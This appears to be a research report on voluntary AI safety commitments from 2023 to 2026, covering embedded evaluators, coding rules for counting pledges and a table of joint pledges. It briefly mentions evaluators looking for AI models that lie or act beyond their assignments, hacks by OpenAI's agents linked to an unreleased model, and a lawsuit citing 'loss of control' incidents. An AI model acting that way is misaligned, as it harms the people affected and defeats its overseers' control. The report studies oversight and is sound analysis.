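# Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers: how often and when they are made, and how to forecast the next ones

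## What voluntary safety commitments are and why people count them

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to take a safety measure that no law requires at the time. Companies have promised to let outsiders attack their models before release, to publish the rules they use to judge whether a model is too dangerous to use, and to give independent researchers desks in their offices. Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

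The promises come from a small group of developers, the companies that train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists seven companies that joined the first set of promises gathered by the White House, in July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and the younger laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the corporate signatories of the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear on both lists. Because there are so few firms, a single White House event can change a year's total substantially.

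### Joint pledges, safety frameworks and outside checks

A joint pledge is a single text that several developers agree to, usually at a government's invitation. Because all of them have to accept the wording, it tends to leave out points on which they disagree. In 2023 the companies disagreed about whether to let users freely download their most advanced models, and Ee and O'Brien found nothing in the joint text about how a company should make that decision.

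A safety framework is a single developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Much of the content takes an if-then form: if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the company adds certain safeguards or holds the model back. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Because a single company writes it, a framework can be far more specific than a joint text, and the company can rewrite it at any time.

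External testing is done by an organisation outside the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes quite different kinds of work under that name. Some evaluators measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others examine the company's safety procedures. An embedded evaluator does this with staff who work at the developer and can use its internal systems. An audit, strictly speaking, is an outside check of the developer's conduct against a stated standard, with a reported conclusion, so a test of how well a model hacks is not an audit on its own.

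The kinds overlap. The Accord is a joint pledge, and one of the things its signatories pledged was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A count needs a rule for such cases, or the same promise goes in twice. (The "or" in that phrase will also cause trouble further on.)

### One promise from announcement to revision

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Alongside the essay, Anthropic promised to accept stronger assessment of its models and safety practices by independent evaluators working inside the company.

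The promise took effect on 15 October, 33 days later (own arithmetic). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The article added that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later told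 Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The terms that determine the promise's value were therefore still being negotiated weeks after the announcement.

Someone must then check whether the promise was kept, and it is easy to count work that was already under way. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study that drew on internal company data. Logging it as fulfilment of the September promise would be a mistake. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the work began "well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, and NDTV reports that the data covered a period starting in mid-August, a month before Amodei's essay. The study is still useful as an example of the limits an outside check can face. METR disclosed that it could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but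 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them.

A promise can also change or end. Anthropic's September promise is too recent to have much history of change, but an older one from the same company does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi relays complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Calvin, the third version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The wording is a critic's, but the type of event is clear enough. The policy continues under the same name after a promise is removed from it.

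Each of these stages needs its own date. Announcement dates are enough to measure how often companies make promises, but measuring how long companies take to act also requires the start date. Checking dates matter because a promise that nobody has verified might count as broken after two years, but not after two weeks. If a record-keeper overwrites the old entry when a company revises its policy, a developer that weakened its promise will look the same as one that never promised more.

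### Why governments ask for promises, and the objection

Governments considering rules for AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Voluntary promises avoid part of this problem because no legislature has to vote for them, or repeal them if they turn out badly. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the 2023 promises one year on, several people credited them with speed and flexibility, and with letting policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. In the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies said they intended to keep the promises in force until regulation covered substantially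 the same issues.

There is also a technical argument for voluntary commitments. A law that prescribes every safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and the people who know most about the systems work for the companies. Ee and O'Brien add that companies may worry about antitrust law when they share safety information with rivals, and that a White House endorsement may ease that worry.

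Defenders also say that voluntary promises can have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that once a company has made a promise in public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could punish it for breaking that promise. It adds that the government wouldn't need to run a licensing scheme, because companies choose their own auditors. If something went wrong, the audit reports would help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

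The standing objection to voluntary commitments is that they lack enforcement. The Accord creates no penalties and designates no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review notes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a three-part test of accountability from political theory: outsiders can see what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Voluntary promises only partly meet the first condition. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that when companies report red-teaming (deliberate attacks on their own models to find flaws), the public learns neither the results nor what exactly the testers were looking for. The promises don't meet the other two conditions because they create no such body. The company that made the promise interprets it, chooses who checks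 it, and may rewrite it.

Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the British government's testing institute, and judged voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Their weakness matters because, in his view, they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgment, and six cases can't establish causation.

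How well the Cato Institute's reply meets this objection depends a lot on how a promise is worded, because an agency can only punish a broken promise if somebody can show that the company broke it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories, gave Transformer an example from 2023. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the wording was so loose that a scheme which excludes many problems with the models arguably complies. The Accord's wording is similarly soft, since companies "should" put its controls in place, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A company can visibly break a promise to give six named outsiders laptops and desks, but probably not a promise of "robust" internal controls, so the threat of enforcement is weak for the second kind.

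People also dispute whether voluntary commitments lead to law or replace it. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation, and the 2026 text can be read either way. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to codify its steps later, while Eastland describes the accord as an effort to sidestep new government rules. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

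### Who needs the counts, and what counts as committing

Much of the case for voluntary promises is a prediction that companies will make them quickly and mostly keep them, and that legislators will learn something from watching. If someone has recorded past promises and whether companies kept them, a legislator choosing between a bill and another round of promises can check that prediction. Forecasters need the same record to calculate a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happened in comparable past periods.

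More recently, investors have also had reason to follow these commitments, because a promise could delay a product or be cited in a lawsuit. NDTV reported in November 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

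Journalists mainly need to know whether an announcement is new, so they need the dates of earlier commitments. The Center for AI Safety judged that the Accord went little further than what leading developers had already promised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced embedded evaluators weeks earlier.

All of these people will eventually ask something like "Will a developer commit to outside audits by June?" That question has more than one answer, as an example from a period with a known outcome shows. Suppose a forecaster in August 2026 had to say whether OpenAI would commit to outside audits by 31 October.

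OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Anthropic's pledge on 12 September with one of his own, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 22 September, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. A week later its president signed the Accord. The contracts came in November: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. (The page with Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* carries the date 13 November.)

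For each meaning of "commit", the table uses the earliest public statement or agreement by OpenAI that fits. The answer is yes if that statement or agreement is dated on or before 31 October 2026.

| What counts as committing | First date that fits | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any promise to have outside experts test models | 21 July 2023 | Yes, three years before the question |
| A promise of employee-like access for evaluators | 12 September 2026 | Yes |
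| Signing a joint text that calls for an external auditor or evaluator | 29 September 2026 | Yes |
| Agreements with named embedded assessors | 16 November 2026 | No |
| Agreements that actually give employee-like access | None by late November, according to critics | No |

Critics dispute the last row. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved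 list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

An audit needs a standard to check against, so OpenAI's reply about standards would also be a problem for a forecaster who uses the strict meaning of "audit". Zvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four projects also don't examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He judges that the November agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but clearly do not satisfy Altman's pledge. A forecaster who bet on OpenAI keeping its word would therefore win or lose depending on which of the two promises, made 17 days apart (own arithmetic), the question was about.

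## Deciding what counts as one commitment and how to date it

The answer about OpenAI's audits depended on what "commit" meant, and the same problem arises for every entry in a list of promises made since 2023. Whoever compiles the list has to set the rules before collecting anything, because rules written afterwards tend to fit the promises already found. The rules involve five choices, made roughly in this order: what counts as one commitment, what counts as new, what counts as voluntary, which date to use and which source to use.

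### The unit

A compiler can get five different totals from one short text, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies accepted its eight commitments in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, record that eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. To score the signatories, the paper splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

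| Unit | Total | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 1 | How often do companies agree on a joint text? |
| Signing round | 3 | How often does a group of companies sign up? |
| Company-event | 16 | How often does a company commit itself? |
| Company-commitment pair | 16 × 8 = 128 | Which topics has each company covered? |
| Company-indicator pair | 16 × 30 = 480 | How much of the text has each company carried out? |

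Counting each pledge text once is the simplest option and the hardest to manipulate, but it leaves out Apple's signature, because Apple signed a text that already existed. Counting each round of signatures includes it. The wording also changed between rounds. In July the promises covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, but by September they covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The July wording would have covered almost nothing that a company well behind the leaders was likely to build.

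The finer units carry more information about content, but they depend heavily on how the text was drafted. Wang and Huang's team took two indicators from the promise on outside reporting of flaws and seven from the promise on public reporting, so the second promise weighs three and a half times as much in a count of indicators (own arithmetic). The choice of unit can also change a finding. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers' revision notes failed to identify changes to their safety frameworks. The share of material changes left unidentified was 64% when counted by commitment and 49% when the same changes were grouped by section of the document.

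For a record of announcements, the company-event is the best compromise. Each text that a company signs as a whole counts as one commitment and gets one row, labeled with the joint pledge it belongs to. If sixteen companies sign a pledge in three rounds, a user can then group the sixteen rows into three rounds or one pledge. The label matters because those signatures are not sixteen independent decisions, and a forecaster who treats them that way will be much too confident about the rate of commitments.

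Counting company-events measures the frequency of commitments but not their importance. The July 2023 round counts as seven events and Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators counts as one, although that promise probably requires more of a company than any single signature in 2023 did. Anyone who wants to measure importance needs another column.

### What is new

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations accepted another joint text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Parts of it were new, but in one passage the signatories affirm "current best practices" and list the eight White House topics again. Nine of the sixteen, including Google, had already signed the White House text (own arithmetic), so this passage was a new commitment only for the other seven, including xAI.

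It seems better to log repeated promises and flag them, but leave them out of the default count. Otherwise a company could raise its total by saying the same thing every month. Repeats are still worth logging because a company that restates a promise to a new government shows that it still stands by it, and a researcher who studies public signalling would want every restatement.

The coder then needs a way to tell a repeat from a stronger promise. Zhu offers a usable test, which counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a consequence. Rewording a promise without changing its force doesn't count. The coder should apply this test to the wording the companies accepted. For example, the Seoul signatories' promise to "work toward information sharing"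 looks weaker than the White House announcement, in which companies "commit to sharing information". But the White House page is a government's summary, so the coder should check the accepted wording before recording a weakening.

**A revised framework.** Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers. Counting only first publications gives 12 events, and counting every labelled version gives 31, nine of them from Anthropic (own arithmetic). The larger number captures real activity, but a new version can weaken a company's promises as well as strengthen them. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept 56 commitments as they were, weakened four and added one, so counting version 3.1 as a new safety commitment would give the company too much credit. Revisions should get their own type of row, with a column for whether the company strengthened its promises,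 weakened them or did both. The coder should not offset these changes against each other, since one addition does not cancel one removal.

The Seoul signatories undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In Zhu's list, seven developers' first frameworks are dated February 2025, and six of those seven had signed at Seoul in May 2024 (own arithmetic). A coder who ignores the Seoul promise will see a sudden burst of new commitments in February, although most of the companies were meeting a deadline they had already accepted.

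The May promise gets its own row because it was the best clue a forecaster had in 2024 about what would happen in early 2025, even though agreeing to write something later takes little effort. The publication goes into that row as the promise's fulfilment. The framework also gets its own row, because it contains specific promises that the Seoul text did not. A flag on that row shows that an earlier promise had set the deadline, so anyone studying what makes companies act can exclude the flagged rows.

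### What is voluntary

A new law can make a voluntary act compulsory. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2023, but California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), now requires it of large developers. DLA Piper (2026) compares the dates of the three American state laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) separates the two stages of the Illinois law.

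| Law | What it turns into a duty | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Managing severe risks from the most capable models; the Code is one way to comply | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety, transparency and reporting duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage | State disclosure and protection of whistleblowers | 1 January 2027 |
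| Illinois SB 315, second stage | A safety framework and an independent annual audit | 1 January 2028 |

A signature on the EU's Code is better coded as "partly required" than as voluntary or compulsory. A company may lawfully refuse to sign, but most of the Code's content is based on legal duties that bind developers whether they sign or not. Zhu reports that signatories must keep a safety framework, reassess it at least every twelve months and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days. The signature gets one row, and the separate measures inside the Code get none.

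California law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the statute, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company may choose to include a promise that the law doesn't require, but once the promise is in the framework, the company is legally bound to keep it. The coder should therefore record the promise's legal status as of the announcement, and whoever later checks fulfilment should record it again.

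Companies also act before a law takes effect. Zhu dates the first version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025 and a new xAI framework to 30 December, 13 days and 2 days before SB 53 took effect (own arithmetic). A later version of the Anthropic document repeats the statute's language almost word for word. If the coder looks only at effective dates, both documents count as voluntary, which is clearly wrong. Using the signing date would fix that, but it would also count as required the acts of companies that move years before they have to. It is safer to keep a separate value for acts that an enacted law will require later.

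Audit promises made in late 2026 may belong in that middle group. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of AI developers. The duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which adds that California and New York have no equivalent. A company above that threshold that accepts the auditor clause in the September 2026 White House Accord is partly promising what Illinois will require of it from 2028. For a smaller company, the same promise would be purely voluntary. A promise to provide desks for outside evaluators is different, because none of the three states' audit or framework duties requires it.

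### The date

The natural date for a commitment is the day the developer first states it publicly. For a joint pledge, that means the day each company joined. METR notes that four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the original sixteen, so dating all twenty to May 2024 would put those four too early.

A commitment's date is the date the developer first published it, because the developer is the one making the promise. Another party may have published evidence of it earlier, as with Transluce's page on its OpenAI assessment, which predates OpenAI's own. That earlier date belongs in a separate column, since it can show when the parties had reached a deal.

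Dates also differ in precision. METR's *Published company policies* gives only months, so versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy both appear under April 2026, while Zhu dates them 2 April and 29 April. Months are precise enough for a yearly total, but not for measuring a delay like the 33 days between Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators and the start of the work. Even a date given to the day can be less precise than it looks. Zhu enters Microsoft's revised framework under 1 February 2026, with the version label "feb-2026". That day was a Sunday, so it may well be a placeholder for a document with only a month on it. A column for precision (day, month or "no later than") is easy to add and keeps readers from mistaking a placeholder for an observed date.

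A capture by the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of web pages, usually shows only that a company posted a page no later than the day of the capture. If two captures differ, the page changed at some point between them. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same address or version label. In one of them, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covers but kept the version number at 1.1.

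### The source

A chief executive's post is the hardest case to decide. A chief executive can make the company do what the post promises, and the public reasonably reads it that way, though such posts are short and a company can later point to a more careful document as its real position. Another reason to count posts is that excluding them would remove Sam Altman's September pledge from the 2026 record, and with it the shortfall that critics see in OpenAI's November contracts.

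The post counts if it contains a promise by the company, and the coder notes the channel. To identify a promise, the coder can use Zhu's grammatical test, which requires that the developer be the subject of the sentence and that the verb commit the developer to something. Anthropic's own promise passes, but Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down fails because the industry is the subject.

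Zhu accepts verbs of any strength, from "must" down to "may", which makes sense for tracking how a text changes over time. A list of new commitments needs a higher bar, or every "we may consider" would count as an event. "Will" and "commit to" should be enough, and "intend to" could be included with a flag. The Accord uses "should", which is not among the verbs Zhu lists, so the signature has to establish the commitment instead. The coder should write down that exception before a second case comes up.

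The best evidence of a commitment is the developer's own document, followed by the government's text for a joint pledge, then news reports. Secondary lists help find events but shouldn't be the only proof of one, a rule Zhu followed. Even careful professionals disagree about simple facts. The law firms Skadden and Wilson Sonsini say the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins says 7 July. The difference hardly matters for a law that takes effect in 2027, but it would decide a forecasting question with a deadline of 6 July.

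### Do two coders agree?

If two people apply the rules separately and reach different answers, the rules are not finished. The share of cases on which they agree flatters them, however, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two coders each read 100 announcements, and each accepts 60 as new voluntary commitments. By chance, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both no in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e = 0.52. If they agree on 88 of the 100, κ = (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75, which means they achieved three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

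The White House study shows why correcting for chance matters. Two members of the team separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial but did not report κ. About 53% of the answers in their final scores are yes. If each scorer's first answers had a similar share, chance agreement would be about 0.50 and κ about 0.51 (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, which more training for the coders would not have fixed.

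The correction can also be harsh. When Zhu had disputed rows coded again blind, the new codes matched on 93% of the decisions about whether a change was material. Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of κ, came out at only 0.43. Some 93% of those rows were material, so a coder who answered "material" every time would also have matched most of them. A compiler should publish the raw share and the corrected figure together, for each rule separately. (The second coders in that study were language models, and Zhu acknowledges that no human other than the author coded the material.)

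Coders tend to disagree mostly about one distinction. In Zhu's data, it was whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly. In a list of commitments, it will probably be whether a commitment is new. The remedy is to test the rules on a sample, settle the cases on which coders disagree, finalize the rules, and then code everything again from the start. If the rules change partway through coding, the early and late rows will follow different definitions.

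### How many events are missing?

Perfect agreement between coders tells nobody about events that neither of them saw. Ecologists have a similar problem with fish in a lake, and their method carries over. Two people make separate lists of commitments under the same rules. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them, the true total is roughly

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

In an invented example, two lists of 40 and 30 events have 24 in common. The first list therefore contains 80% of the events on the second. If it also contains 80% of all events, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 46 different events, so about four are missing from both.

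The estimate assumes that an event's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. This assumption fails for commitments because a White House ceremony is much easier to find than a changed paragraph on page 12 of a policy. Famous events tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap. Because the estimate divides by the overlap, it comes out too low.

The error can be large. Suppose that 20 of the 24 shared events were so famous that nobody could miss them. Setting those aside leaves lists of 20 and 10 obscure events that share 4, which implies 50 obscure events. Adding back the 20 famous ones gives a total of 70, rather than the 50 estimated from the full lists. Estimating prominent and obscure events separately is therefore worthwhile, even though the small numbers make the estimate for obscure events shaky.

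The two compilers must also work independently. If both started from the same tracker, their lists will share its entries and its gaps, and the formula will estimate that they missed almost no commitments, even if the tracker left out many.

### Where the data come from and what they miss

METR's list is the obvious starting point for frameworks, but it covers little else. Other kinds of promise can be found in *AGORA*, a database of AI laws and policies from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which has a separate collection of corporate policies and commitments. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a single person decides whether a document belongs in the database, and that the screeners draw partly on other researchers' informal lists. This makes it risky to use AGORA as one of the two "independent"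 lists.

AGORA counts documents, so the White House pledge is one entry however many companies signed it. AGORA labels the White House text "enacted" and the Seoul text "proposed", although companies had agreed to both, so filtering for enacted documents leaves out Seoul. ETO's *Documentation* says the project does not currently prioritise archiving successive versions of legislation in progress, and warns against drawing broad conclusions about China or Britain from the few documents it holds. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same data, describes its roughly 1,000 documents as mostly English-language government proposals from the United States.

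The bias towards English also affects records of company promises. None of the twelve developers with a published framework on METR's December 2025 list is Chinese, although Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul. An English-speaking compiler can't tell from the list whether Zhipu published nothing or published something the compiler couldn't read. Partial translations can also distort comparisons. Zhu compared the 2026 framework of the Korean company Naver with an English summary page of its 2024 framework, and acknowledges that this exaggerates how much Naver added.

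Company news pages are the best source for dates but the worst for keeping old documents. Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep. Zhu got 14 files from the Internet Archive but could not recover three earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework that the company had withdrawn. The compiler should save a copy of every page on the day of coding, because the link may no longer work by the time somebody disputes the row.

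Deleted pages and growing press attention both make recent years look busier than they were relative to earlier ones. A page from 2023 has had three years to disappear, compared with a few weeks for a page from last month. In 2026, reporters were covering how many laptops one evaluator received from Anthropic, while a similar arrangement in 2023 might have left no public trace. To test for the effect of press attention, a compiler can record how each event first became public, then recount only the events that a company or government announced itself. If the rise since 2023 shrinks a lot in the recount, some of it came from increased press coverage.

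## Joint pledges made with governments, 2023 to 2026

Joint pledges are the easiest commitments to find, because governments announce them prominently, so they make a good first test of the counting rules. Each row below is one round in which AI developers accepted a joint text. The last column gives the days since the previous counted round, as calculated for this report. A dagger (†) marks a provisional row, whose details need checking against an official page before use. A double dagger (‡) marks a row outside the default count.

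| Date | Convener and text | Signatories | Main promise | Deadline | Monitoring | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House, voluntary commitments | 7 | Eight commitments on testing, security and reporting | None | None | – |
| 12 September 2023 | White House, second round | 8 | The same eight, with a different scope | None | None | 53 |
| 2 November 2023 | UK government, Bletchley Park statement | 9 companies, unsigned | Cooperate with governments on testing new models | None | Governments take part in the tests | 51 |
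| 16 February 2024† | Munich Security Conference, election accord | 20 | Counter deceptive AI content in elections | The 2024 elections | None | 106 |
| 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea, Seoul commitments | 16 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Next summit, in France | Companies report on themselves | 95 |
| After May 2024 | Seoul, later signatories | 4 | As above | As above | As above | Not calculated |
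| 26 July 2024 | White House, third round | 1 (Apple) | The eight commitments of 2023 | None | None | 66 |
| 12 September 2024† | White House, image-based sexual abuse | 6 | Keep abusive images out of training data and model output | None | None | 48 |
| July 2025†‡ | European Commission, EU Code of Practice | Open list | Manage severe risks, among other duties | Set by EU law | EU AI Office | Not counted |
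| 19 February 2026† | Indian government, New Delhi summit | Not established | Share data on AI use; test in more languages | None | None | 525 |
| 4 August 2026‡ | White House, review before release | Not public | Let the government examine models before release | None | Government officials | Not counted |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None at signing | None at signing | 222 |
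| 3 December 2026‡ | White House, milestones for the Accord | The same 6 | Dates for parts of the Accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | White House task force | Not counted |

The count excludes the EU Code because EU law requires most of its content anyway. It also excludes the August 2026 framework, which is unpublished and so isn't a public promise, and the December milestones, which add dates to an accord that already has a row in the table.

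Official pages give the dates of the White House rounds under President Biden. Biden spoke on 21 July 2023 with most of the company leaders present (Biden, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the September group as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple's signature appears in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The dates for the Accord and its milestones come from press reports that quote the documents.

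The first seven counted rounds spanned 419 days. Later intervals depend heavily on which doubtful rows are counted. Without the New Delhi row, the gap before the Accord grows from 222 days to 747. Also counting the unpublished August framework splits that gap into one of 691 days followed by one of 56. Both rows should be settled before calculating an average interval. All of these figures are this report's own arithmetic.

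### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text that the first seven companies accepted. They promised to:

1. test models for dangerous abilities and other flaws, using company staff and outside experts, for every major public release;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy);
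4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with a watermark;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, including its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. research AI's risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The last of these is about useful products, so 16 of the 128 company-commitment pairs have little to do with safety (own arithmetic).

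The promise on testing is the most specific. Testers must pay attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps with hacking, can control physical equipment, or can copy itself. But the promise covers only models released to the public, so a company could leave a dangerous model untested if it used the model only internally. That gap looks much worse now than it did in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, links the hacks that OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026 to an unreleased model.

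Promises in the July text that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, practically every major model released since then is covered. If it means the time of each new model's release, a model is covered only when it is more powerful than everything else on the market.

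The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* from September, instead covers new models that are more capable than the signatory's own best. This brought in companies well behind the leaders, such as Salesforce, but the two rules are nearly equivalent for a company already at the frontier. A smaller model that is weaker than its maker's flagship is still not covered, however capable it is by 2023 standards.

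The September text covers more models but loosens companies' obligations. Red-teaming and information sharing now have to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Testers need to look at the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the introduction now recognises that different companies have different responsibilities. Some of this is sensible, since a company that makes only an image generator has little reason to test whether the model can replicate itself. The reference to contractual obligations is more worrying, because a company writes its own contracts. Under the coding rules, the September round both strengthened and weakened the July text, and the coder should record both. Apple's row also needs a note, because the announcement of its signature does not specify which scope it accepted.

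The Seoul signatories did not weaken the promise on information sharing, because the companies had already accepted the softer wording, "work toward information sharing", in the July 2023 text.

Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Critics made a similar complaint about the Accord three years later.

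### Bletchley Park and two narrower pledges

The Bletchley statement is a weak example of a joint pledge because the British government wrote it as chair and no company signed it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so the ten names represent nine companies.

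British officials also described the result in three different ways. In the statement itself, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. According to the one-sentence summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they agreed "to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models". The UK government's statement on the whole summit (2023) went further and reported agreement on "state-led testing" of those models before release. Letting a state test a product before launch is a much larger concession than recognising that something is important, which commits nobody to doing it. The row stays in the table because two of the three versions report an agreement, but it needs a flag because a later check for "state-led testing" would hold companies to words that only the government used.

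The February 2024 Munich accord on elections is narrower. Its signatories, which included social media companies as well as AI developers, promised to work against AI-generated content that could deceive voters that year. It was hosted by a security conference rather than a government. This row does not belong in a count limited to government-backed promises about severe risks.

The September 2024 pledge on image-based sexual abuse responded to a call to action from two White House bodies, which had invited technology companies to curb such abuse, including AI-generated images. Apple's July 2024 announcement mentions this call. One of the pledge's six signatories, Common Crawl, is a nonprofit that collects web pages for others to use as data, so the row counts as five company-events if only AI developers are included.

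### What Seoul required, and by when

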